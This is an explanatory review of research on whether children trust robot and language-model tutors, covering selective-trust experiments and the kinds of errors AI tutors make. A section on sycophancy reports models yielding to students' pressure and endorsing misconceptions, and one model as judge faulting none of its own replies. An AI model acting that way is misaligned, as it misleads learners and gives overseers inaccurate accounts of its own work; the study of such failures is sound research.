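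Baumann and colleagues showed that children do not have to think a robot is alive to learn from it. Preschoolers saw the robot NAO name familiar objects correctly while a person got them wrong, and then heard the two give different names for new objects. The five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot, even though they knew it had mechanical insides. The three-year-olds accepted names from both equally. Baumann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Cozmo, a robot without a human shape, and got the same pattern at both ages.

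This does not directly contradict Brink and Wellman, because a child can think a robot is full of wires and also that it thinks. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, come closer to separating the two ideas. Their informants did not speak and the robots showed minimal agency, but five-year-olds still sided with the accurate robots. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent person. In both sets of experiments, the alternative to the robot was someone who had just made obvious mistakes. The results show that five-year-olds will accept a machine's competence once they have seen it, but do not show that they expect every machine to be competent.

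### Trusting a robot as a person or as a computer

If children think a robot must be right because it seems human, then any human quality should make it seem smarter. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's study tests this fairly directly, because its robots differed only in how they were described. The same 96 children rated the thinking robot, the feeling robot, one that could feel only hunger, pain and tiredness, and one with no human capacities, all on the same scale from 0 to 3.

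| What the robot could do | Similar to children | Smart | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, remember and choose | 1.32 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| Feel happiness, sadness and love | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Feel hunger, pain and tiredness | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| None of these | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The children found the first three robots about equally similar to themselves, but they rated the thinking robot as much smarter and were keener to learn from it, so similarity to a human was not the only thing that mattered. They also rated the robot that could feel hunger as smarter than the one with no human capacities, although the experimenter had told them that neither could understand things with its mind. By about nine and a half, children no longer reliably rated these two differently. Younger children may therefore think a robot is smarter if it seems human, but this effect is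 modest and appears to fade with age.

Children may also believe a robot because it seems like a computer rather than a person. The post on OUPblog suggests that a child who thinks robots are infallible, like calculators, might accept anything they say, while one who thinks of them as ordinary machines, like a toaster that burns the toast, might resist being taught by them. Flanagan and colleagues raise a related concern that people may consider search engines, voice assistants and LLMs more reliable than humans because these technologies have easy access to more information. A pupil who thinks this way could trust a robot tutor without attributing any human quality to it except knowledge.

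Children's choice of informant depends on the question, which fits this explanation quite well. According to Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's summary of earlier experiments, children prefer technology for plain facts, history, some areas of science and questions about machines, but not for personal, emotional or moral matters, or for biology and psychology. Younger children distinguish less carefully between these topics. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which younger children trusted voice assistants to give accurate personal information as well as facts, although a device usually has no way of getting that personal information.

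Sorting questions by subject makes sense when a child is choosing between a person and a simple machine. It is a poor guide to an LLM, which learned biology and history from the same kinds of text. A child who doubts a robot's answers about biology but readily accepts its answers about history may be no safer from its mistakes.

Studies of whom children would consult can also overstate how much they believe the answers. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (2026) describes research in which 18 families with children aged five and six received an Alexa speaker. Science and technology made up 24% of the children's questions, practical matters such as the weather 18%, and personal information 9%. In a separate experiment, about 30 children of the same age were more likely to ask an Amazon Echo than a person about obscure animals. When both gave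 answers, the children showed no significant preference for either source. Mao found a similar gap in physical science, where children tended to choose the robot to question, even after it had been inaccurate, but accepted the person's answers.

Children don't seem to start out trusting robots more than people. On the first turn of the word-guessing game, before either partner had a record, 62% of children followed the suggestion of NAO, the robot, and 61% followed that of Anne, the woman. Random guessing would have produced about 33%. The children had no other clue to the right name, so following the partner was reasonable. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) likewise found no substantial difference in trust when preschool and school-age children played in person with a human or a humanoid robot. Results in the wider literature vary with the measure. *Child–Robot Relationship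 Formation* (2019), a review, reports that children trusted people more in some situations and robots as much or more in others.

The belief most likely to make a pupil accept a wrong answer is therefore that the robot knows the subject. Children who thought NAO knew a lot followed it more often, and children who heard that a robot could think were keener to learn from it. Five-year-olds learned from robots they knew were machines. A teacher who explains that the robot is not alive and has no feelings would correct some false beliefs, but probably not the belief that it knows the subject. The explanation might even encourage pupils to think of the robot as a computer that looks up facts. Most of this evidence comes from children under ten, so it is less certain how teenagers would respond. The German ninth-graders who asked why they should not just use their phones were evidently comparing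 Pepper with another way of looking things up.

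## Whether children stop trusting a robot that has been wrong

Psychologists have good evidence that young children believe a person less after that person has been wrong. This is part of selective trust, which means believing some informants more than others, usually because of how accurate they have been. If children treat robots the same way, a child who expected a robot to know the answers would believe it less after hearing it call a ball a chair, and a tutor that made mistakes would soon lose its influence over her. Selective trust is the best reason to doubt the premise that children accept a robot's wrong answers more than its record warrants.

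### How the experiment works

Most experiments on selective trust are variations on one procedure, which *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes in its classic form:

1. The child watches two informants name familiar objects, such as a ball or a cup. One always gives the right name and the other always gives a wrong one.
2. The informants then give different names to an object that the child has never seen. The names are usually invented, such as "kaka" and "hoho".
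3. The researcher asks the child what the object is called.

In the first step, the child can tell who is right because she already knows what a ball is. She has no such knowledge in the last step, so her only useful evidence is the informants' records. If children choose the name the accurate informant gave clearly more than half the time, they must be using those records. When the informants are people, children do this reliably from about age four.

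In another version, each child meets only one informant, who is either accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then compare how often the two groups accept the informant's new names. This design is closer to a lesson with a robot tutor, because a pupil usually hears only the robot's answer and can accept it or not.

When a child has to choose between two informants, a small difference in trust can look like a large one. Suppose a child thinks a robot has a 90% chance of being right and a woman has an 85% chance. If the child always picks the answer more likely to be right, she will side with the robot every time, even though she trusts the woman almost as much.

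### Robots that get familiar words wrong

Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What?*, used two live NAO robots at a daycare centre in Winnipeg, Canada. The robots looked and sounded the same, and an assistant in the room controlled what they said. The robots named four familiar objects for each of 17 children aged three to five, with one getting them all right and the other getting them all wrong. The robots then used the same invented word, such as "ferber", for different unfamiliar objects, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. The children handed over the object the accurate robot had named 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

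The robots' past accuracy made no reliable difference when the task was harder. For example, both robots called their object a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for the "cheena", a word that neither had used. A child who believed the accurate robot should have worked out that its object was the gilly and handed over the other one. The children's choices did not differ reliably from chance. The children may have forgotten which robot was which, since the two were identical except for where they sat.

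The children were also no more willing to follow the accurate robot's instructions than the inaccurate one's. The first time the robots disagreed about where to put a basket of toys, the children split almost evenly. The second time, 13 of the 17 followed the robot that had been wrong, but the researchers did not count this difference as statistically reliable. With so few children, only the result for the simple task is very informative. It suggests that three- and four-year-olds, who made up nearly all of the group, can trust a robot less because of its mistakes.

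A larger experiment in Singapore compared a robot's mistakes with a person's. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 children aged three to five in 2017 and 2018. Each child watched either NAO or a woman name familiar objects and then decided whether to accept that informant's names for new ones. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements to keep the two comparable. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so the child would not feel pressure to agree with the informant.

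Children believed the accurate robot about as readily as the accurate woman. After mistakes, children older than about four years and seven months distrusted the robot and the woman to a similar degree. Younger children were more willing to believe the inaccurate woman than the inaccurate robot. Li and Yow suggest a reason in an earlier conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?* Very young children tend to believe what people tell them, even people who have been wrong before, and may not readily extend this habit to robots. At every age in the study, then, mistakes reduced children's trust in the robot at least as much as their trust in the woman, the opposite of what the worry about robot tutors would predict.

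### Why some children seem to prefer the robot

Another experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged three to six online videos of a robot and a human naming objects. Both were accurate in one group, only the robot in another, and only the human in the third. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that parents guided their children through the videos, and that the children said whom they wanted to ask about each new object and, after hearing both names, which one was right.

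When only one informant had been accurate, children preferred the names that informant gave, whether it was the robot or the human. When both had been accurate, they favoured the robot, but Dolan's headline leaves out that condition. The result is compatible with Li and Yow's, because children who trust an accurate robot and an accurate person about equally still have to choose when the two disagree, and they could choose the robot because they like it more. Many of these children probably liked the robot more, since they also tended to choose it as a friend and as someone to tell a secret to.

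The age differences are harder to reconcile. Dolan reports that younger children leaned more towards the robot and older ones more towards the human. In Singapore, younger children judged the robot more harshly than older ones did. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, Canadian three-year-olds were also less ready than five-year-olds to side with an accurate NAO against an inaccurate person.

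The findings may disagree partly because the children faced different choices. In Singapore, the younger children were lenient towards a person who made mistakes. The three-year-olds in Canada could side with the robot only by rejecting a person, which they may have been reluctant to do. But when Stower and colleagues' two informants were both accurate, children could pick the robot without treating the human as unreliable. Robots were also new to many of them, and watching videos at a computer with a parent differs from sitting in front of a robot. None of this fully explains why the trend with age reverses.

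Young children may also recognise that a robot is accurate before they are willing to believe it over a person. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a person pointed at an empty one. When the boxes were opaque, three-year-olds asked the robot for help more often. In the two studies Goldman and colleagues presented at a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, three-year-olds hesitated to side with an accurate robot, while five-year-olds did not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that children come to value accuracy over social characteristics as they get older, which matches the results from Singapore and from Baumann and colleagues' experiment.

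The children in the video experiment also tended to say that an inaccurate human had acted on purpose, but they did not tend to say this about an inaccurate robot. Stower and colleagues conclude that a robot's mistake does not necessarily make children less keen to spend time with it.

### Science and mathematics

Invented names test only a narrow part of what children will learn from a robot. The Oxford thesis tested 107 Chinese children aged four to six on science and mathematics as well as the usual object names. The children saw a still picture of NAO with a synthesised voice, and a video of a woman. In each subject, either the robot or the woman made true statements about familiar objects and the other made false ones, such as that turtles have wings on their backs or that ice melts when it gets cold. The two then made conflicting claims about something unfamiliar. For example, one said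 that a red object floats in water and the other said that it sinks.

After the robot had been wrong about the familiar things, children still accepted 23% of its new names, 28% of its claims in mathematics, 33% in life science and 36% in physical science. When the woman had been wrong instead, they accepted 13% of her names, 27% of her claims in mathematics, 29% in life science and 25% in physical science. Children mostly chose the accurate informant in every subject, but less consistently outside simple naming.

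The questions may explain part of the difference. A child has no reason to think that "kaka" is a better name than "hoho", but she may have her own idea about whether a red object looks heavy enough to sink. If the informant with the bad record happens to agree with her, she may accept its answer anyway. The same could happen in a science lesson, where pupils often arrive with mistaken ideas. A pupil might still believe a robot that had been wrong several times if its next mistake matched what the pupil already thought.

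The thesis does not show whether mistakes in one subject reduce trust in another, because each subject had its own robot in a different colour and the researcher told the children that each pair of informants was new. A school would more likely use the same robot tutor in every lesson. If it got a sum wrong, a pupil might reasonably doubt its arithmetic but still trust it in history lessons, or she might stop trusting it altogether.

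### How many mistakes it takes

In most of these experiments, an informant is either always right or always wrong. The word-guessing game that Flanagan and colleagues described in 2024 better shows how children respond when a reliable robot starts to make mistakes. Each of the 168 children, aged four to seven, played with a recorded partner, either NAO or a woman, who suggested the right name on the first four turns and a wrong one on the last four. After every turn, the child learned the correct name from the screen and the experimenter. The researchers also had 168 adults play the same game online.

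Children followed the partner more often after it had been right twice. Their trust was still high on the fifth turn, when it gave its first wrong answer, because they had not yet seen it make a mistake. The table shows what they did after they found out about its mistakes. The ranges cover six groups of 28 people, who differed in whether they played with the robot or the woman and in how their partner reacted to its mistakes.

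| Mistakes revealed so far | Children who followed the next suggestion | Adults who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

With three names to choose from, random guessing would match the partner's suggestion about 33% of the time. Most children therefore forgave one mistake but no longer relied on the partner after two. Whether the partner was the robot or the woman made no reliable difference overall.

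The six- and seven-year-olds were the most sceptical. They followed the partner less often than the four- and five-year-olds even while it was right, and they were quicker to doubt it when it admitted a mistake without apologising. Their rate of following it fell by 45 percentage points from the first five turns to the last three, compared with 33 for adults. The younger children's drop did not differ reliably from that of either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school take a word game more seriously because they are used to adults judging their answers.

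In *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019), 66 children aged four to seven and 62 adults looked for a hidden sticker over six rounds. Each time, a person told them the wrong location, and they found out it was wrong after guessing. Both groups soon stopped believing the person, although Flanagan and colleagues note that the adults took longer. This may be because adults have met many informants who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. So a seven-year-old who hears a robot make several obvious mistakes in a row may be harder to mislead than her parents.

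Trust can also recover. In an experiment published in 2020, Di Dio and colleagues had 94 Italian children aged three to nine play a guessing game with a live NAO robot and, on another day, with a person. The partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, then the child guessed. The partner was always right until the child had copied it three times in a row, then wrong until the child had gone against it three times in a row, and then right again. If a child did not change her behaviour, the game moved on after ten rounds.

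The researchers scored each stage from 0 to 8, with higher scores for children who were quicker to trust the partner or slower to stop trusting it. Scores were about 1.2 points lower when the partner was regaining the children's trust than when it first earned it, for both the robot and the person. Three-year-olds were the most trusting, and those who understood that people can hold false beliefs tended to trust less. Trusting less was sensible because neither the robot nor the person could see where the doll was, so their early success could only have been luck.

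### When a robot apologises

Flanagan and colleagues also varied what the partner did after each mistake. One version shook its head and said, "oops I made a mistake." Another did the same and added, "I am so sorry." A third pointed and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." After two mistakes, children were less likely to follow the third partner, which had misled them on purpose, than to follow either of the others. Adults were no less likely to follow it, even though they could see that its intentions were bad.

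The apology mainly affected the older children. When the robot only admitted its mistakes, they trusted it less than younger children did, but this gap did not appear when it also apologised. They were also more willing to follow an apologetic robot than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children expect people to apologise out of politeness, but take an unexpected apology from a machine as sincere, and perhaps as a promise not to repeat the mistake.

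The evidence for this is fairly thin. Only 28 children were paired with each version of each partner, perhaps half of them six or seven years old, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The odds of a child following the apologetic robot were estimated at about 3.3 times the odds for the apologetic woman, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.1 to 10 times. This comparison does not establish that an apology works better for a robot than admitting the mistake without one.

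If the effect is real, it is not obviously good for pupils. The apologetic robot was just as wrong on the following turns as the others, so a child who kept believing it because it had apologised got more answers wrong. A designer could reasonably add apologies to keep pupils from abandoning a tutor that is usually right. But the apology should come with a correction, and it should not suggest that the robot will be more accurate in future unless something has changed. Apologising also requires the robot to detect its mistake. NAO's apologies were scripted, and the researchers already knew the right answer, whereas when a language model makes a false statement, there may be no signal that it is wrong.

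Children don't always take a mistake as a sign that an informant is unreliable. At the end of the game, the researchers asked them why their partner had started giving wrong answers. Some thought it was an accident, or that the robot was broken. Others thought it had tried to trick them, and one child said that "she wants us to think for ourselves". A pupil who accepted this last explanation might still believe a tutor whenever it seemed serious.

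### When errors seem to make no difference

The clearest results come from experiments with children aged seven and under. Two experiments with somewhat older children found no measurable loss of trust, which might suggest that schoolchildren overlook a robot's mistakes.

In the first, published in 2023, 72 children aged seven to ten worked on a computational thinking task with the small robot Cozmo. NAO also took part, and the researchers varied whether it made an error. The error had no measurable effect on how competent or trustworthy the children thought NAO was, how much they liked it, what they told it about themselves, whether they followed its recommendations or how well they did the task. A study of 72 children could easily have missed a modest effect, and the researchers list the way they staged the error among its limitations. One mistake by a robot that is otherwise helpful is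 also much weaker evidence against it than getting every familiar word wrong. Most of the children in the word-guessing game also forgave a single mistake.

The second experiment used a different kind of failure. In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested 59 children aged eight to ten, nearly all Portuguese, with a simple nodding robot called Simon, which a researcher controlled from elsewhere. Simon told each child to ask it to call the researcher back into the room. When the child asked, Simon replied "Sorry I do not understand" three times. Before and after this, the children rated Simon from 1 to 5 on questions such as how much they trusted it and how well it knew how to talk with them. The ratings did not change reliably.

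The children's behaviour did change. They repeated the request more slowly, made it more specific or added "please", and became more frustrated with each failure. Some ignored the robot for a while, looked for the researcher or gave up. A school that relied on questionnaires would have missed this. But these changes are not evidence that the children believed Simon less, because Simon had told them nothing false. It had only failed to understand them, and many responded by changing how they spoke.

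When a robot relies on speech recognition, a pupil may not be able to tell a mishearing from a factual mistake. If she asks about nerves and gets an odd answer, she might assume the robot misheard her. She would often be right, but the assumption would also give her a reason to excuse the robot when it had heard her correctly and given a wrong answer.

### Mistakes that a pupil cannot recognise

The experiments on selective trust all give children a way to find out who was wrong. A four-year-old already knows that a ball is not a chair, and in the word-guessing game children learned the answer within seconds from a buzzer and the experimenter. A pupil who hears for the first time that Tesla invented the alternating-current system has neither prior knowledge nor feedback to check the claim against. She is most like the children on the fifth turn of the game, when the robot gave its first wrong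 answer after four right ones and most of them accepted it. If nobody corrects the robot afterwards, she has no reason to be more careful with its next claim.

The robots in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a useful tutor would. The invented robot from the earlier example makes 100 statements in a week, 4 of them wrong. If the pupil already knows enough to check 25 of them, and the mistakes are spread evenly, she will catch one and correctly work out that the robot is about 96% accurate. But she still won't know which 3 of the remaining 75 statements are wrong. If she stopped believing all 75, she would reject 72 true statements to avoid 3 false ones.

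She is also unlikely to hear two recognisable mistakes in a row, which is what it took for most children in the word-guessing game to stop relying on their partner. If 1 statement in 100 is a mistake she can recognise, and mistakes are independent, the chance that a given pair of consecutive statements are both recognisable mistakes is 1 in 10,000. At 100 statements a week, this would happen about once every hundred weeks. Real mistakes may come in clusters, for instance when the robot misunderstands a whole topic, and she would then be more likely to notice. However, Flanagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which four-year-olds kept learning from a person who was occasionally wrong, as long as the person was also sometimes right. A tutor that makes scattered mistakes among many correct answers might therefore keep most of a child's trust.

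The statements that a pupil can check may also give her too good an impression of the robot. She can check only what she already knows, which is mostly easier or more familiar material. Suppose the robot gets all 25 of these statements right, and its 4 mistakes are among the 75 that are new to her. She will think it never makes mistakes, but it is wrong about 1 in 19 of the things it is teaching her. In the standard experiment, an informant that names a ball correctly is also the better guide to a new object, but a language model could name every ball and cup correctly and still get Tesla's place in the history of electricity wrong.

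When children don't know whether an informant has been right before, they may rely on how sure the informant sounds. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 four- and five-year-olds preferred to believe a confident person over a hesitant one. When the confident person had been wrong before and the hesitant one had been right, older children were more likely than younger ones to favour the hesitant person. But this again required them to know who had been wrong. If a robot states true and false things in the same assured voice, a pupil can't tell from its voice when it is wrong, and may find a hesitant classmate who knows better less convincing.

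Selective trust should therefore protect pupils more from the mistakes of a robot tutor that is often wrong than from those of one that is usually right. Most children from about the age of four or five will probably stop trusting a robot that repeatedly gets familiar things wrong, perhaps as quickly as they would stop trusting a person. The evidence is much weaker for children over seven and almost absent for teenagers. Even a child who tracks a robot's accuracy perfectly can pick up a false belief from one that is right 96% of the time. Children can therefore learn some of a robot's mistakes even if they trust it no more than its record warrants.

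## The mistakes language-model tutors make

Children can lose trust in a robot over a mistake only if they recognise it. How far this loss of trust protects them depends on what kinds of mistakes LLM tutors make and how often.

### Which mistakes a pupil could notice

A wrong final answer is usually the easiest mistake to check. Suppose a robot tells a pupil that 402 − 178 = 234. If she thinks to check, she can add 178 to 234, get 412 instead of 402, and see that the answer is wrong.

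A tutor can give a right answer with a wrong explanation. For example, a robot might correctly tell a child that 0.4 is larger than 0.35, but add that shorter decimals are always larger. Checking only the answer would miss this mistake, and the child might later use the false rule to decide that 0.4 is also larger than 0.75.

A tutor can also misread a pupil's working. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 38 = 26 because she took the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The robot tells her that she borrowed a ten and forgot to take it off the tens column, but that mistake would have given 24. She knows she never borrowed a ten, so she has evidence that the robot is wrong. But she has also just learned that her answer was wrong, and she may assume the robot understands why better than she does.

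A tutor's mistake is much harder for a pupil to notice when the tutor is agreeing with her own wrong answer. For example, a pupil might say that an eighth of a pizza is more than a quarter because 8 is more than 4, and that her brother told her so. If the robot replies that her brother is right, she has no reason to suspect a mistake, because the robot has only confirmed what she already thought.

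A child would have to check another source to catch a false or outdated fact. For example, a robot might tell her that Jupiter has more moons than any other planet. This was true for a few months in early 2023, until astronomers confirmed dozens more around Saturn.

Finally, the robot may answer a question she did not ask. Suppose she asks what fifty divided by five is, the speech software transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", and the robot answers "three". She can hear the mix-up if the robot says "fifteen divided by five is three", but if it says only "three", she may write that down as the answer.

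### How often current tutors are wrong

Older models made many simple mistakes. GPT-3.5, for example, got some Year 3 mathematics wrong, which is taught to children in England at seven or eight. Leading models now solve mathematics far harder than anything schools teach, including problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If a tutor built on one of these models misleads a pupil about fractions, it is probably not because the model cannot do fractions.

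*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes an experiment in British schools with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, which ran in May and June 2025 on Eedi's mathematics platform. LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, drafted messages for text chats with pupils who had got a question wrong. One of 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced each message before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the drafts they had edited or replaced and found five factual errors, about one for every 700 drafts overall.

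None of the five errors taught a false rule. In three of them, the model seems to have misstated the pupil's answer. For example, it told a pupil who had answered "Impossible" to a probability question that they had said "Certain". One other draft asked for three numbers when there were two, and another included a stray word in Chinese characters. Pupils could have noticed most of these errors, since they knew what they had answered.

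The rate is low partly because LearnLM's instructions included the question, the correct answer, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Its input was also typed, which ruled out speech-recognition errors. The count may be too low as well, because the tutors searched for errors only in the 926 drafts they had changed, so any mistake they overlooked in a draft they approved was not counted. About a third of the tutors' edits, or 9% of all drafts, aimed to improve "factual or contextual clarity", although many of these drafts were probably confusing rather than false.

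The arrangement does not seem to have harmed the pupils. After a session with the supervised model, they got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The true difference could range from slightly negative to about 12 percentage points. Eedi has since begun a larger trial, which its *Launched* describes as a test of how much information about the individual student affects the quality of AI tutoring.

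Mistakes appear to be more common when nobody checks the messages. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations that adults, mainly college students, had with 35 chatbots set up by their teachers. Most of these chatbots ran on versions of Claude. A language model that the researchers had tested against their own judgements found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. A typical conversation had seven messages, three or four of them from the chatbot. If each conversation had four replies, all equally likely to be wrong, about 2.6% of replies would contain a mistake, nearly 20 times the rate in the Eedi trial. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different subjects and counted errors differently.

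False statements were a minority of the mistakes in these conversations. In 53.8% of the conversations, the chatbots skipped a step that the teacher had asked for. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a study of AI tutoring in mathematics up to about age 14, shows a similar pattern. Its breakdown of tutors' failures puts factual errors, including wrong verdicts on a pupil's answer, at 4.8%, and vague questions that avoid teaching anything at 23.4%.

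The instructions given to a model can change its error rate considerably. Liu and colleagues asked 200 college students to pose as the intended users of ten of the chatbots. Half the students used the original chatbot, and half used a version with added instructions, which included telling it to base claims on evidence and check its reasoning. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% with the modified ones, but the modified chatbots gave answers away too early slightly more often. Two schools could therefore buy robots that run on the same model but make mistakes at quite different rates.

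### Misreading a pupil's work

Language models are noticeably worse at working out what a child has done wrong in a sum than at doing the sum. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested models from four companies (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant) on tutoring conversations from an earlier competition. An automatic judge found that their replies recognised a mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases, but located it in only 72.5% to 78%.

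A tutor could also get the perfect score by calling every answer a mistake, because every student answer in the competition's data is wrong, as Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *MisconceptDialogue*. They tested five small models that anyone can download and run on another collection of conversations, in which three quarters of the answers were right. When the models could see the whole conversation, they recognised only about 20% of the right answers as right. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, had the lowest overall score of the five in this test. It was the best at naming the misconception behind a wrong answer, but it picked the right one from a list of 55 only 54.5% of the time.

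A pupil can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a pupil working out (−8) − (−5). The pupil takes 5 from 8 to get 3, then adds a minus sign because the question has negative numbers in it. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. A tutor that checks only the answer will tell the pupil that the work is correct.

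The study used real pupils' written explanations from Eedi to test whether models could tell sound from flawed reasoning when the answer was right.

| Model | Flawed reasoning caught | Sound reasoning wrongly called flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 45% |
| T5-small, trained for this task | 57% | 5% |

The first column is based on only 61 examples of flawed reasoning, so small differences in it mean little. The second column is more informative. The two Llama models, which a school or company can run on its own computers, caught about as many misconceptions as Gemini, but they would have wrongly corrected between a third and nearly half of the pupils who understood the problem. Even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for each real misconception it found, because few right answers come from flawed reasoning.

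Some cheaper models are therefore worse at tasks that matter in tutoring. Price is an imperfect guide, since Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's less expensive models. The concern is greatest for robots that run a small model on board to protect pupils' privacy. Such a robot might do primary-school arithmetic well and still tell a child that her correct method is wrong.

Tutors that look at handwritten work can also misread pupils' mistakes. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 11 models released in 2025 described images of real pupils' answers to mathematics problems. In comparisons within the same problem, the models were about 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate when the work contained an error. One pupil had drawn 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, but a model counted 9, the number in a correct solution. For the four models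 checked for this kind of mistake, between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions matched the work of pupils who had solved the problem correctly.

Lucy and colleagues suggest that models tend to treat solutions as correct because the mathematics in their training data is mostly correct. A gap remained after one of the researchers neatly redrew a sample of the work, so untidy handwriting was not the main cause. A robot that reads worksheets through a camera might therefore miss mistakes that a teacher would see, and it would describe struggling pupils' work least accurately.

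### Agreeing with a pupil who is wrong

A tutor can also correct a pupil and then back down. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested this with scripted students and two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced with newer ones. A student stated a common misconception, the model replied, and the student then pressed it to agree. The researchers counted how often the model's next reply endorsed the misconception or made the correction much less clear.

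| How the student pressed the tutor | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Brought in advanced ideas that did not apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, each model gave way in about 14% of its replies. The true figure may be higher. The same two models also judged the replies, and the researchers settled their disagreements. As a judge, GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own replies. The researchers also checked 98 replies on which both judges had agreed and found 10 more in which the tutor had given way. If those 98 were typical, the overall rate would be about 23%.

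These percentages apply only to students who push back. A nine-year-old who is wrong about falling objects may well tell a robot that her teacher said so, though she is unlikely to bring up relativity. If the robot then agrees with her, she may become more confident in her mistake, because the robot seems to have considered the matter and changed its mind.

### Mishearing children

All these tests used text or images, but a robot tutor that listens to pupils will also make mistakes in recognizing speech. Engineers usually measure these by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. When the software transcribes "What is fifty divided by five?" as "What is fifteen divided by five?", one word in six is wrong and the tutor's answer is useless. If the software had dropped "is" instead, the word error rate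 would have been the same but the answer would have been right.

Small error rates add up over a sentence. If speech-recognition software gets 5% of words wrong, and the errors are independent, it will transcribe an eight-word question correctly about 66% of the time. At a 10% error rate, this falls to 43%. A language model can often work out the meaning from the remaining words, but it is much less likely to recover a misheard number or name. The software has more trouble with children's speech than with adults', so an error rate measured with adults would probably underestimate the errors in a classroom.

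The robot also has to wait until the child has finished answering. In their experiment with the nodding robot Simon, Parreira and colleagues had the robot interrupt about half of the 59 children by asking its next question while they were still answering. Of the 25 interrupted children whose reactions the researchers could analyse, 21 went on to the new question, and only two finished their first answer. If a robot tutor cut pupils off like this, it would be judging incomplete answers, and most pupils probably wouldn't object.

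Simon's later failures to understand the children were more obvious to them, and more frustrating. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) describes similar trouble among pupils practising English with a voice chatbot. Early difficulties sometimes led these pupils to reflect and improve, but more often frustrated them when they had no support. A robot that mishears a question and answers it anyway may cause less frustration, but it gives the pupil less reason to suspect a mistake.

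### What learners do with a chatbot's mistakes

Even adults with time, a textbook and a financial incentive miss most of a chatbot's mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning from a chatbot that gave some wrong information. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the chatbot taught introductory statistics to 177 college students and adult learners, and the researchers had programmed its errors in advance. Participants could consult an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button on every reply. They still had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

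Participants who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors. The errors therefore probably reduced the number of right answers by more than half. These scores come from practice during the session, so they do not measure how many false beliefs participants retained. The reporting rate may also understate how many errors participants noticed, since some may have had doubts without pressing the button.

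Many participants checked the chatbot's replies only if they conflicted with what they already thought, which is little help to a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew more than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors, and those who knew less about statistics lost more marks because of those errors. A primary-school pupil would often be in a worse position than these adults, because she knows less and cannot reread what a robot has said aloud.

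One possible remedy is for the tutor to express doubt. The group that built the statistics chatbot tested this in a later experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). Learners adopted fewer incorrect responses when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding about incorrect responses.

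If a chatbot always sounds unsure, learners can't tell from its wording which answers to doubt. They can only rely on it less overall, so they avoid some wrong answers but also disregard some right ones. The researchers recommend making the chatbot's signals of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged even when they stop using it. They also tried shorter replies, which helped learners spot errors in logic but did not make them consult other sources more.

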